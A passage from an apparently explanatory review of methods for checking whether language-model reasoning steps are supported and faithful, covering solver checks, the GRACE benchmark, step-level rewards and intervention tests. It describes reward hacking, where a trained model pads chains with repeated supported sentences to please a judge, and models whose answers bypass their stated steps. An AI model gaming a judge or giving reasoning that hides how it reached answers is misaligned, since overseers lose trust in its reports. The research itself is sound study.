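In the first row, the added premise is identical to the step. Any statement follows from itself, so the step passes the solver's test whether or not the question contains the statement. A language model has to decide whether it does. A model could support the invented rule that nice people are white in the same way, by proposing it as common sense. The system would at least list the rule as a premise, where a reader could object to it.

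The second row shows how much the solver's result depends on the exact wording of a premise. Feng and colleagues write that their system would have found a contradiction if the chain had said Charlie is at most 15. But the premise they give implies only that Charlie is at most 18, so he could still be 15 or younger. The solver would find neither a proof nor a contradiction, and the model would have to look for more premises. To expose the error, it would need one that also set a lower limit on his age.

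The experiments used Claude 3.5 Sonnet on ProofWriter, biomedical questions from BioASQ and tax-law questions from SARA. The last row of the table is calculated from the published figures above it.

| | ProofWriter | BioASQ | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, all chains | 75.8% | 81.4% | 80.0% |
| Chains that passed | 45.2% | 25.3% | 15.2% |
| Correct answers, chains that passed | 94.1% | 84.3% | 87.0% |
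| Correct answers, chains that failed | 61% | 80% | 79% |

On ProofWriter, chains that passed the check had the right answer 94% of the time, compared with 61% for chains that failed. On BioASQ, the difference was only four points. In medicine and law, most chains failed the check, and about four in five of those still had the right answer. Because the experiment measured the correctness of answers and not of steps, it cannot show how many of these failed chains, if any, contained faulty reasoning that the check rightly caught, or how often mistranslated steps pass.

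Feng and colleagues also returned the detected errors to the model and asked it to revise its chain. Verification pass rates rose to 60.1% on ProofWriter, 33.4% on BioASQ and 25.2% on SARA. Accuracy hardly changed, falling from 75.8% to 74.1% on ProofWriter and rising by 0.6 points on BioASQ and 1.4 on SARA.

Using the check to choose training examples worked slightly better. Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model, scored 47.5% on ProofWriter before training, 51.1% after fine-tuning on chains that passed the check, and 47.3% after fine-tuning on randomly chosen chains. Feng and colleagues attribute the difference to the higher share of correct answers among the chains that passed.

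### Four types of step

*VeryTrace* sends only some of the reasoning to a program. Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues (2026), in *VeryTrace*, have a language model translate an existing chain into a small formal language with four types of step:

- **Assume** takes a premise from the problem's context.
- **Compute** gives a calculation, such as x = 2 * 15, and its result. A program repeats the calculation.
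- **Deduce** names its premises and a pattern of inference, such as concluding B from "A" and "if A then B". A language model judges whether the conclusion follows.
- **Conclude** states the final answer, and a language model judges whether the earlier steps support it.

A program also checks that each step refers only to earlier statements. When a problem has constraints that the translation can express as formulas, such as squares that a robot must not enter, the program tests them at every step. If any check fails, the system identifies the faulty step and asks the model to revise its reasoning, up to five times.

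The Fiona problem involves no calculation. All three inferences would be deduce steps, which a language model would judge, so the formal notation would not provide a solver's guarantee. How much of the checking a program does varies widely with the task. A program carried out 80.7% of the calculation checks on problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, but only 2.8% on CLUTRR.

Zhong and colleagues compared their system with ordinary chain-of-thought, using the same Qwen3 reasoning model for every role. Accuracy rose from 83.3% to 90.0% on AIME, which is two more correct answers out of 30. It rose from 60.3% to 89.3% on planning routes for a simulated robot, and from 36.0% to 70.0% on CLUTRR. But on CLUTRR, a method that has the model write and answer its own checking questions did about as well, at 70.3%.

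Most of the improvement in planning did not depend on checking calculations and constraints mechanically. When Zhong and colleagues had a language model do those checks too, planning success averaged 86.7%, compared with 90.3% for the full system in the same test. The mechanical checks mattered more in larger worlds, where the plans were longer.

The translation has two stages, which are meant to stop the model from adjusting the context to suit the chain. In the first stage, the model extracts the facts, assumptions and constraints from the problem without access to the chain. But the published prompt for the second stage partly undoes this, because it instructs the model to add any assumption that appears in the chain but not in the extracted context. An assume step then passes the check as long as its assumption is consistent with the context. The rule that nice people are white is consistent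 with everything in the Fiona problem, so this invented premise could pass.

In a separate test on solutions to GSM8K problems, the verifier accepted 9.7% of the flawed solutions and rejected 11.4% of the correct ones. These rates include both translation mistakes and mistakes in judging the steps. Zhong and colleagues tried to assess the translations separately by having a language model rate them out of 10. The average rating was 7.72 when the verifier was right and 7.55 when it was wrong, a difference too small to show how much translation contributed to the errors.

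### Reasoning as a graph

A model can also write its reasoning in executable form from the start. In *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer with a graph in which each node is either a number or an operation on earlier nodes. For the problem about Roger's tennis balls, the graph would contain the numbers 5, 2 and 3, a node that multiplies 2 by 3, and a node that adds 5 to the result. A program would run the graph and get 11.

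Four models with 2 to 4 billion parameters first learned to imitate reference graphs. Then, in reinforcement learning, each model wrote 16 graphs for a problem, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely. For arithmetic, a graph scored points for having a valid format, giving the right result and sharing values with the reference graph. On ProofWriter and EntailmentBank, the graph links facts to conclusions. Its score depended on how closely it matched a reference proof, and no solver checked whether each conclusion followed.

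The table shows average accuracy across the four models. To make GSM8k+, Senatorov and colleagues changed the meanings of the arithmetic operators in GSM8K so that models could not succeed by remembering the original answers. iGSM contains computer-generated arithmetic problems, and MATH contains problems from high-school competitions.

| Problems | Graphs, both training stages | Fine-tuning on written solutions | Reinforcement learning on free-form reasoning |
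|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k+ | 35% | 24% | 8% |
| iGSM | 59% | 49% | 32% |
| MATH | 19% | 40% | 61% |
| EntailmentBank | 13% | 4% | 0% |
| ProofWriter | 61% | 48% | 10% |

The scoring in the last two rows favours the graphs, because an answer counts only if the whole proof matches the reference. The free-form models in the last column were trained with rewards for correct answers and format, not for reproducing a particular proof. The arithmetic results, which are a fairer comparison, are mixed. Senatorov and colleagues suggest that the free-form methods did better on MATH partly because the models had already seen many of its problems. Another likely reason is that the graph leaves no room for exploratory work, and a model may need to try several approaches to a competition problem before settling on a calculation to write down.

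The GSM8k+ results also show the benefit of having a program run the graph. In a separate experiment, the models had to state an answer themselves after writing the graph. Running Qwen3-4B's graphs gave the right result for 44.3% of the problems, but the model's own answers were right for only 0.2%. Its answers matched those to the original, unmodified problems 42.0% of the time, so it apparently answered from memory after writing usable graphs.

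The models were also given an intervention test, which changes the written reasoning and checks whether the answer changes accordingly. Their answers agreed with the graph both before and after the change in 40% to 52% of cases on iGSM, MATH and ProofWriter, and in none on GSM8k+. A program that computes the answer from the graph avoids this mismatch by design.

### Problems that resist translation

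Problems written by people are harder to translate than those generated by a program. GPT-4 produced runnable translations for at least 99% of the generated ProofWriter and PrOntoQA problems, but for only a third of the AR-LSAT questions, which include conditions such as "Xena and exactly three other technicians repair radios". Newer models probably produce fewer broken formulas, but some sentences can't be adequately translated into the language a solver accepts.

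Rules with exceptions are hard to express in first-order logic. If red people are usually nice, the formula ∀x (Red(x) → Nice(x)) is too strong, because it implies that every red person is nice, even one whose neighbours find her rude. Without the rule, the solver cannot infer from someone being red that they are probably nice. Pan and colleagues suggest logics that assign probabilities or weights to rules, but they expect these to be harder for language models to write.

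Other problems are easy to translate but do not have a deductive answer. In bAbI's induction task, a solver asked for the colour of Greg the lion would return "unknown", which is logically correct but would be marked wrong. A solver also could not reach many of EntailmentBank's looser conclusions unless someone supplied the missing premises.

Finding acceptable premises can be harder than finding the right notation. Chains failed VeriCoT's check most often because the system could not find enough support for a step.

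## How often do reasoning steps go beyond the context, and can training reduce it?

Most chains about medicine and law failed VeriCoT's solver-based check, but this does not show that most went beyond the context, because a sound step also fails if the system mistranslates it or cannot find its premises. Measuring how often models go beyond the context requires judging whether each step, as written in ordinary language, is faithful to the context or makes an unsupported claim.

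### Four ways to score a step

A program can compare the trace with a reference proof, as Creswell and colleagues did for their fine-tuned system. Their measure, shared steps divided by distinct steps, is the Jaccard similarity of two sets, here the steps A of the trace and the steps R of the reference:

J(A, R) = |A ∩ R| / |A ∪ R|

In the Fiona problem, the reference proof has three steps, which conclude in turn that Fiona is nice, kind and white. The trace with the invented rule that nice people are white shares only the first step and adds one that the reference lacks, so it scores 1/4. Another trace could infer "Fiona is kind" directly from "Red people are nice", "Nice people are kind" and "Fiona is red", and then conclude that she is white. This trace is valid, but it shares only the last step with the reference, so it also scores 1/4.

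Comparing only the statements taken from the context distinguishes these two traces. The valid one uses the same four statements as the reference and scores 1. The other shares two statements with the reference, out of five in total, and scores 2/5. But this version ignores the conclusions, so a trace that drew nonsensical conclusions from the right four statements would also score 1. Both versions need a reference proof, which most questions don't have.

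An entailment classifier, a model trained to estimate whether one text follows from another, needs no reference. The verifier in NLProofS is similar. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026), annotators checked 200 chains sentence by sentence to test the classifier HHEM-2.1, which had 86% precision and 83% recall. If these figures refer to finding unsupported sentences, the classifier missed about one in six of them, and about one in seven of the sentences it flagged was in fact supported.

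A classifier that compares each sentence with the whole context can also accept an invalid argument, such as "Nice people are kind and Fiona is red, so Fiona is kind", because that context implies the conclusion.

A language model used as a judge can consider the whole trace and explain its verdict, but judges disagree. Pham and colleagues had three models judge the same 160,000 traces. In 79.2% of cases, all three agreed on whether a step was supported, and in 62.1% they agreed on the type of error. Two of the three belonged to the Qwen3.5 family, so some of the agreement may reflect shared biases.

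Human labels are the usual standard for testing the other methods. Pham and colleagues' annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 on whether a step was supported, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If annotators would agree on half the steps by chance, this means they agreed on 91%. People are too slow and expensive to label 160,000 traces, and context can also sway their judgments. The annotation screen highlighted the correct answer, which may have made steps towards a wrong answer look more suspicious.

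### What GRACE found

GRACE, the benchmark that Pham and colleagues published in June 2026, contains traces from ten models. Eight are open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters, and the others are GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-3-Flash. Each model received a question and its source passages, and had to reason step by step using only those passages and cite them.

The questions come from four datasets. MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. ReClor contains short arguments from American business and law school admission tests, and those in LogiQA come from Chinese civil service exams. Many exam questions ask for something outside the passage, such as a new fact that would weaken the argument. Pham and colleagues used a language model to filter these out, which removed 65% of ReClor. The same filter and a minimum length removed 52% of LogiQA.

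They sorted the errors into eight types. The first four in the table come from the exam questions and the last four from the Wikipedia questions.

| Error type | What the context says | What the model wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed reasoning | A group must be united to influence legislation | Inability to unite is necessary for influence |
| Wrong argument reading | An alliance fought against Napoleon | Napoleon was part of the alliance |
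| Rule violation | Berto does not go to Canada | Berto goes to Canada |
| Overreaching claim | Almost all advances in genetics raise ethical dilemmas | Every advance does |
| Groundedness violation | Nothing about where the film director Mario Bava died | He died in Rome, because a passage mentions an embassy there |
| Contradiction | The French won the Battle of Borodino | The Russians won |
| Confusion | Finland and the Netherlands have different words for a type of college | Both use the Dutch word |
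| Evidence neglect | The Circus Maximus dates from the Old Kingdom era | The passages do not give a date |

An invented premise would usually count as a groundedness violation, the most common error on the Wikipedia questions, at 46.2%. In evidence neglect, the model overlooks a fact instead of adding one.

The error types came from Qwen3.5-27B's criticisms of individual steps, written in its own words. A program grouped about 30,000 criticisms into 138 clusters, which the researchers merged into eight types. Repeating the process with Gemma-4-31B produced the same eight. However, people did the final merging both times, and some choices look debatable. In the second round, the largest group under "wrong argument reading" was called "False Negative Context Claim", which sounds more like evidence neglect. The counts for each type are less reliable than the list of types, because when the researchers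 sorted Gemma's criticisms into the original clusters, reversed reasoning made up 13.3% of the exam errors, compared with 25.7% for Qwen.

For the test set, Pham and colleagues picked 437 traces (2,044 steps) on which the three judges disagreed. Two people independently labelled every step, and a fifth annotator settled any differences. They marked 49.0% of the steps as unsupported on 2WikiMultiHopQA, 44.0% on MuSiQue, 30.8% on ReClor and 29.4% on LogiQA.

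The selection favoured difficult cases, so these are not typical error rates. It left out many traces where every step was clearly fine and others where a step was clearly wrong. The typical rate could be higher or lower, depending on which group is larger. The selection also complicates comparisons between models. The three open models with 27 to 35 billion parameters had the lowest average rate, 23.8%, compared with 43.7% for the smaller open models and 58.1% for GPT-4o-mini. But those three belong to the same families as the judges whose disagreements determined which traces were included.

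Nie and colleagues, who did not select for disagreement, used Qwen3-32B to judge every sentence that two small models wrote while answering questions about news articles. For a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters, 21% of the sentences were unsupported when the answer was right and 41% when it was wrong. For Qwen3-1.7B, the rates were 8% and 20%. Long chains give a model many chances to write an unsupported sentence, and only 6% of the DeepSeek model's chains had none. These figures depend on one model judge and describe models much smaller than the leading ones.

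In GRACE's test set, 49.5% of the traces with at least one unsupported step still reached the right answer. Pham and colleagues show two ways this can happen. In one trace, the model had to find the main airport of a footballer's home city. No passage gave the location of his club, but the model knew that Bromma is a district of Stockholm and correctly answered Stockholm Arlanda. In another, the model had to apply a principle that defined fraud as selling something one knows to be defective. A man had sold a bicycle as sound while knowing very little about its condition. In its first step, the model accepted that this was fraud. In its second, it noticed that the man had not known about the defect, and it chose the right answer. The first step still counts as unsupported despite the correction.

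A model can answer one question correctly despite a misunderstanding that leads it to answer another incorrectly. Nie and colleagues took correct answers whose reasoning chains contained unsupported sentences and had GPT-5.2 write new questions about the same articles, designed to trigger the same mistake. The DeepSeek model failed on 59% of the new questions and Qwen3-1.7B on 49%. Both rates overstate the risk, because the researchers wrote five questions for each article and kept the one that caused the most errors.

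### How well models find unsupported steps

Pham and colleagues scored detection with F1, a kind of average of precision and recall that is low if either is low. The last row of the table is a baseline calculated for a detector that flags every step. This detector has perfect recall, and its precision equals r, the share of steps that are unsupported, so its F1 is 2r/(1 + r). The average over the four datasets is 54.9, assuming that the published scores measure detection of unsupported steps.

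| Detector | Finding unsupported steps (F1) | Naming the error type (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 81.5 | 72.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.5 | 58.4 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 77.5 | 58.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.6 | 54.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.6 | 27.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on GRACE | 71.2 | 61.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.8 | 26.9 |
| Flagging every step | 54.9 | – |

Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B did worse than flagging every step. Gemini-3.1-Pro did far better, but if its precision and recall were equal, it would still miss almost a fifth of the unsupported steps. The test is unusually hard, so the same models should do better on ordinary traces. It also puts Qwen3.5-27B at a disadvantage compared with Gemini and GPT-5.4, which had no part in selecting the steps. Qwen3.5-27B was one of the three judges used for the selection, and the test set contains many steps on which it disagreed with the other two.

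Removing the descriptions of error types from the prompt lowered Gemma's score from 77.5 to 68.8 and Qwen3.5-27B's from 74.6 to 68.7. Judging one step at a time, instead of the whole trace at once, lowered Gemma's score to 67.3 but raised Qwen's slightly, to 75.6.

Fine-tuning made the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model almost as good a detector as models several times larger. This matters for training because the detector must use little enough compute to run on every step a model writes.

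### Rewarding the steps as well as the answer

Reinforcement learning often rewards only the final answer, so it also reinforces any unsupported steps in solutions that get the answer right. If a model invents the rule that nice people are white and correctly concludes that Fiona is white, training reinforces the invented rule.

Pham and colleagues tested a simple remedy on three Qwen3 models. One version of the training rewarded only the answer, measured by how many words it shared with the correct one. The other added the fraction of steps that a small model, fine-tuned on GRACE's training data, judged to be supported. The table shows the percentage of supported steps, as judged by Qwen3.5-27B:

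| Model | Before training | Rewarding answers | Rewarding answers and steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 67.7 | 63.6 | 74.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 77.3 | 77.7 | 78.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.3 | 76.1 | 79.1 |

Rewarding answers alone made the steps worse in two of the three models. The added reward improved the steps in all three, but the gain over the untrained model was substantial only for the smallest. The added reward did not reduce accuracy. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 53.2 on the Wikipedia questions before training, 60.2 with answer rewards and 63.5 with both.

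Two groups published methods called FaithRL in February 2026. *FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) assigns credit or blame for the outcome to individual steps. During training, Llama-3.3-70B checks whether each sentence uses only the evidence that the question requires. If a solution does better than the model's other attempts, training reinforces only its supported steps. Otherwise, training penalizes only its unsupported steps. A trace that reaches the right answer about Fiona through the invented rule would thus get credit for "Fiona is nice" but neither credit nor a penalty for the invented step.

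The method also changes the reward for the answer, to discourage guessing. Let x be the share of questions that the model got right before training, and y the share that it got wrong. A correct answer then earns y, a wrong answer costs x, and declining to answer an answerable question earns 0. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering pays only if

p × y > (1 − p) × x, which means p > x / (x + y)

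Before training, Qwen2.5-7B got 59.2% of the MuSiQue test questions right and 16.3% wrong. With these values, it should answer only if it is more than 78% likely to be right.

Gui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on MuSiQue and tested them on MuSiQue, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. The tests mixed answerable questions with others whose passages lacked a necessary fact, where the correct response was "I don't know". The table shows Qwen's average results, and its last column is calculated from the published scores.

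| Training | Correct | Wrong | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 16.2% | 32.0% |
| Ordinary answer reward | 82.8% | 14.4% | 5.5% |
| New answer reward only | 79.8% | 8.8% | 22.5% |
| Credit for steps only | 77.8% | 12.0% | 20.4% |
| Both (FaithRL) | 82.4% | 7.3% | 20.7% |

FaithRL gave roughly half as many wrong answers as the ordinary reward, and its accuracy was only 0.4 points lower, but much of the reduction in wrong answers came from caution. The model declined about 20% of the questions it could have answered, compared with about 6% under the ordinary reward. It nearly made up for the lost accuracy by recognizing more of the unanswerable questions. With Llama, however, accuracy rose from 80.7% to 84.3%.

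The share of supported steps in Qwen's reasoning rose from 51.4% to 82.5% during training, while answer-based methods brought no meaningful improvement. The model had no training in mathematics, but 74.1% of its steps on GSM8K matched the reference solution, compared with 67.5% after ordinary training. These checks concern the evidence a step uses more than its logic. Even when Qwen's traces on MuSiQue used all the required evidence, 72.9% reached the right answer before training and 91.2% afterwards. The method also requires training questions with a known chain of evidence, which limits where developers can apply it.

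Nie and colleagues' FaithRL penalizes unsupported sentences even when the answer is right. If the answer is right, each sentence gets +1 if HHEM-2.1 classifies it as supported by the context and −1 if not. If the answer is wrong, every sentence gets −1. The method also cuts a chain off at its first unsupported sentence and has the model generate a new continuation from there. The two versions have the same beginning, so any difference in reward comes from what follows.

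They trained three models with 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters. The share of unsupported sentences in correct answers to the news questions fell from 21% to 7.5% for the DeepSeek model and from 8.3% to 5.4% for Qwen3-1.7B. Across five datasets, the DeepSeek model's answer score rose from 44.9 to 62.3, and the share of its answers that the context supported rose from 66% to 80%. Without restarting the chain for a second attempt, that share was only 67%, so most of this gain seems to depend on the restarts.

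### Training against an imperfect judge

A model trained to satisfy a judge may learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. This could easily happen with Pham and colleagues' reward. If one of four steps is unsupported, the reward for the steps is 3/4. Adding four sentences that merely repeat the context raises it to 7/8, although the unsupported step is still there.

Nie and colleagues saw something similar in their DeepSeek model. A question asked which of two films, *Wild City* or *Codine*, had the director who was born earlier. The printed chain repeatedly states that Ringo Lam directed one and Henri Colpi the other, and that this "aligns with" the information provided. It includes Colpi's dates, which begin in 1921, and Lam's birth year, 1955, but never compares them. Almost every sentence is supported, but the chain doesn't answer the question. To discourage this repetition, the final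 method deducts points when a sentence closely resembles an earlier one, and deducts more each time the model returns to the same point.

Whether training helps can depend on the judge. Nie and colleagues found that 90.1% of Qwen3-1.7B's answers were supported before training. Training raised this share to 91.5% when the judge was HHEM-2.1, a specialized classifier, but lowered it to 83.4% when the judge was Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose language model. Qwen3-0.6B also ended up below its starting point with Qwen3-8B as the judge.

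Another problem is using the same or similar judges to supply the reward and measure the result. In Pham and colleagues' trial, Qwen and Gemma models labelled the data that trained the reward model. One of those labellers, Qwen3.5-27B, also scored the outcome, along with a different Gemma model. If these models all miss the same kind of error, a model that learns to make that error will appear to improve. Nie and colleagues reduced this risk by training with HHEM-2.1 and measuring with Qwen3-32B. Human labels on traces written before and after training would be stronger evidence in all three cases.

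### Squeezing the evidence

Selection-inference hides the question from the inference call so that the answer has to come from the selected premises. *GRIP* (Teng, 2026) instead always shows the model the whole question, but passes the evidence for each new step through a very narrow channel. Teng argues that a model with full access to both tends to follow the question and its own knowledge, and to treat the evidence as a minor correction. If the channel is narrow enough, the model should learn to use it only for information that the question does not supply.

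For each step, GRIP does the following:

1. **Retrieve.** It finds ten passages and picks the one that makes the model's next step most predictable.
2. **Extract.** A second model cuts the passage down to a short premise, about 11 tokens on average, and an entailment classifier checks that the passage supports it.
3. **Compress.** A small network turns the premise into four numbers and adds random noise to each.
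4. **Infer.** The language model, Llama-3-8B, receives the question, the earlier steps and the four noisy numbers, and writes an inference.
5. **Record.** The program adds the inference to the context, together with the premise in words.

Teng compared GRIP with a control that used the same retrieval and extraction but gave the model each premise as ordinary text. On HotpotQA, the share of claims that the retrieved evidence did not support was 28.7% for the control and 8.6% for GRIP, while accuracy rose from 69.3% to 76.5%. The classifier used to measure unsupported claims had also approved the premises. A second classifier put GRIP's rate at 10.1%, still far below the control's 28.7% under the first classifier. On ProofWriter, unsupported claims fell from 23.7% to 6.8%.

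It is hard to see how the channel could carry a premise. The most information that d numbers can carry through such noise is

(d / 2) × log₂(1 + P/σ²) bits

where P is the strength of the signal and σ² that of the noise. With four numbers and equal strengths, this is 2 × log₂ 2 = 2 bits. Teng puts the limit at about 2 to 4 bits per step. Four bits can distinguish at most 16 messages, which is too few even to point to one fact in a list of 20, let alone to spell out a name or a date.

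Part of the explanation is that each premise stays in the context as text after its step, so the model can read it from the next step onwards. When Teng removed this text, accuracy fell by 8.2 points and unsupported claims rose to 18.4%. This does not explain how the model uses the last premise, because no step follows it. GRIP takes two steps. If a question asked when Michael Baden-Powell's father died, the model could read who the father was before the second step. But if only the second premise contained the date, the model would have to give the date after receiving at most 4 bits of that premise. A correct answer would then depend largely on what the model already knew, which is what GRIP is supposed to prevent.

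Teng's main evidence that the channel matters comes from a test that replaced the four numbers with those from other examples. Accuracy on HotpotQA fell by 35.3 points, compared with 7.5 points for the control. This shows that the model is sensitive to the numbers, but not that they convey the content of a premise, since a model trained with matching numbers might fail when they don't match. Teng also reports that the estimated information shared between the evidence channel and the question fell from 11.2 bits in the control to 0.47. Most of that drop follows from the design, because a channel that carries at most 4 bits can't share more than 4 bits with the question.

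The accuracy and the low rate of unsupported claims may still be real, whatever causes them. But they come from one author and one 8-billion-parameter model, and Teng acknowledges that the mechanism is unproven. Teng also reports that GRIP can replace a rare name with a similar but more common one, a failure one would expect from such a narrow channel.

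## How can one test whether the answer depends on the stated steps?

Researchers can test whether an answer depends on the stated steps by changing the written reasoning and checking whether the answer changes accordingly. They use these intervention tests because reading a trace cannot confirm that its steps produced the answer.

Such a test could settle whether the answers from Creswell and Shanahan's fine-tuned system depend on its inferences, a question they left open. The system still answered almost 30% of ProofWriter problems correctly after they had removed the facts. Suppose its last inference is "The bald eagle is not kind", which is also the statement it has to judge. An experimenter could change this to "The bald eagle is kind" before the halter receives it. If the answer switches from true to false, it depends on the inference. Otherwise, the halter must have got the answer from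 somewhere else, most likely the wording of the question.

### Four ways to change a chain

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) changed the stated reasoning of an Anthropic dialogue model with 175 billion parameters in four ways. In one of their questions, 30% of an imaginary people, the Huhulians, own at least one TV, and 24% of those own at least four. The task is to find the percentage of all Huhulians who own at least four. The model calculated 0.24 × 0.3 = 0.072 and chose 7.2% from five options. The table shows how each change would apply to this chain.

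| Change | What the model receives | If it still answers 7.2% | If its answer changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting the chain short | Only the sentence that 30% own at least one TV | It probably did not need the rest of the chain | The answer depended on the missing part |
| Inserting a mistake | A chain in which 24% has become 20%, which the model then continues | It ignored or corrected the mistake | It followed the altered reasoning |
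| Paraphrasing | The same reasoning in other words | The exact wording did not matter | The wording may have carried information that a reader would miss |
| Filler | A row of dots in place of the chain | It did not need the content of the chain | The content mattered, and not only the extra computation that a longer text allows |

Lanham and colleagues show what happened when they inserted the mistake. The model used the altered figure and got 6%, which was not an option, so it chose 4.67%. They describe this as the closest option, although 7.2% is slightly closer.

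For the first two tests, they plotted how often the model kept its original answer against how much of the original chain it received. The score is the area above this curve. If the answer never changes, the curve stays at 100% and the score is 0. If the model keeps its answer half the time with no chain, three-quarters of the time with half the chain, and always with the whole chain, the score is 0.25. These are the results for five of the eight sets of questions:

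| Questions | Score for cutting short | Score for inserting a mistake | Accuracy without a chain | Accuracy with a chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic exams) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

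The chain of thought changed the answer to more than 60% of the algebra problems but fewer than 10% of the OpenBookQA and ARC questions. A model can also depend on the chain without benefiting much from it. On LogiQA, the chain often changed the answer but barely raised accuracy, so it must have introduced almost as many errors as it corrected.

Filler did not improve accuracy on any of the eight sets, and paraphrasing hardly changed it. The benefit of a chain therefore seems to have come from its content for this model.

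Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes. On seven of the eight sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after writing a chain more often than a 175-billion-parameter model did. In a separate test on addition, larger models relied less on the chain, and every model relied less on it for easier sums. These results are historical, since the chains averaged four sentences and current models may reason for thousands of words.

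### What an unchanged answer can mean

The main objection to these tests is that an unchanged answer may be a sign of competence. Lanham and colleagues illustrate the method with a chain that correctly expands 5! as 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 but gives the product as 100. A model that answers 120 either corrected the mistake or could already produce the answer without the chain, and neither is a fault in ordinary use.

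The model can correct the mistake openly or silently. In the test, it writes the rest of the chain after the mistake, so it could write that the product is really 120. Its answer would then agree with the chain and might well depend on it, but would still be scored as unchanged. If the model instead answers 120 without comment, the chain no longer explains the answer. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, accept that a silent correction may be the preferable behaviour but still count it as unfaithful. This is reasonable because the test concerns whether a reader can rely on the steps to explain the answer, and a silent correction, even a sensible one, means the reader can't.

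However, a model might use its chain when the chain is sound and answer from memory when it finds an error. An unchanged answer would then show that the model could reach it another way, but not that it had ignored the original chain.

The other explanation for an unchanged answer is that the question needed no written reasoning. The model in Lanham and colleagues' experiment already answered 96% of the ARC Easy questions correctly without a chain, so a chain had little to change. A low score on such questions is weak evidence of how the model would use a chain on a problem it could not solve without one.

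If inserting a mistake into the chain changes the answer, this shows that a chain can influence the answer, but not that the original chain did. Cox and colleagues took correct answers from five small models and either replaced the chain with an ellipsis or altered it to imply the opposite answer. When Qwen 2.5 7B judged whether sentences contained anachronisms, the misleading chain changed 78% of its answers, but the ellipsis changed only 6%, so the model rarely needed the chain to reach its original answer.

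### Edits with only one correct response

It is easier to interpret an edit if everyone can agree on what the new answer should be. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, chose four tasks in which the model first writes a structured intermediate result, and a fixed rule then determines the answer from it:

- **RiceChem:** the model fills in a checklist for a student's chemistry answer, and the grade is the number of items marked true.
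- **AVeriTeC:** the model answers yes-or-no questions about a claim, and these answers determine whether the claim is supported.
- **TabFact:** the model writes a query that tests a statement against a table.
- **CRUXEval:** the model traces a short Python program line by line, then gives its output.

One CRUXEval program adds 1 to a number and doubles the result. For the input 3, the correct trace gives an intermediate value of 4 and the output is 8. The experimenters change the 4 to 7 and ask the model for the output again. The model will answer 14 if it follows the trace and 8 if it goes back to the program.

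Let m be the structure that the model writes, y its answer, and C(m) the answer that the rule derives from m. A star marks the same things after the edit. The two scores are

consistency = share of problems where y = C(m)

strong faithfulness = share of problems where y = C(m) and y* = C(m*)

The first score measures whether the answer agrees with the model's own structure. The second also requires the new answer to agree with the edited structure. The table averages the published results over the twelve models, and the drop is calculated before rounding.

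| Task | Agrees with own structure | Agrees with edited structure | Agrees with both | Drop from first to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 63% | 58% | 46% | 18 points |
| AVeriTeC | 70% | 55% | 46% | 24 points |
| TabFact | 29% | 48% | 22% | 7 points |
| CRUXEval | 46% | 30% | 23% | 24 points |

Somov and colleagues report that the drop is about 18 to 23 points on three of the four tasks, slightly less than the average over all twelve models. They conclude that such structures influence current models as context but are not a reliable basis for their answers.

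The drop overstates how often models ignore edits, because agreeing with both versions is harder than agreeing with one. Suppose a model always uses the structure but applies the rule correctly only 70% of the time. If its errors are independent, it will agree with both versions 49% of the time, a drop of 21 points even though it never ignores an edit. Comparing the first two columns avoids this problem. Between them, agreement falls by 15 or 16 points on AVeriTeC and CRUXEval and by about 6 on RiceChem, but rises by 19 on TabFact.

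The largest model shows the clearest sign of bypassing the trace. On CRUXEval, the 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 agreed with its own traces 74% of the time but with edited traces only 17% of the time. The smallest Qwen3 model agreed with each 26% of the time. A large model can work out the program's output directly, so it needs the trace less.

These failures could still be sensible corrections, since an edited trace contradicts the program. However, some edits repaired structures that the model had got wrong, and models followed these repairs less often than they followed edits that introduced an error. This weakens the explanation, because a preference for the truth would produce the opposite pattern. But the repairs came from problems that the model had failed, which were probably harder.

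Somov and colleagues also told two 8-billion-parameter models that someone might have altered the structure and that the structure took priority over everything else. With the most forceful instructions, Qwen3's strong faithfulness rose from 52% to 63% on RiceChem, stayed at 30% on CRUXEval and fell from 31% to 21% on AVeriTeC. Training Qwen3 to prefer answers that followed the edits worked better on RiceChem (73%) and CRUXEval (37%). On AVeriTeC, this training raised accuracy from 63% to 92% but left strong faithfulness at 29%. A model can therefore become more accurate without becoming easier to steer by editing its written steps.

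The gap mostly disappeared when the model used an outside tool. Instead of stating the answer, the model copied its structure into a request to a program, which applied the rule. The difference between the two scores fell below 3 points in most cases. Somov and colleagues attribute much of the original gap to difficulty applying the rule, but on CRUXEval they attribute it to models bypassing the trace. The tool experiment cannot separate these explanations, because the tool removes both problems. It does show that models can usually copy an edited structure correctly even when they would not have answered from it.

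All twelve models have open weights, and the experimenters switched off Qwen3's built-in reasoning mode. The results therefore do not cover models that reason at length before answering.

### Separate contexts

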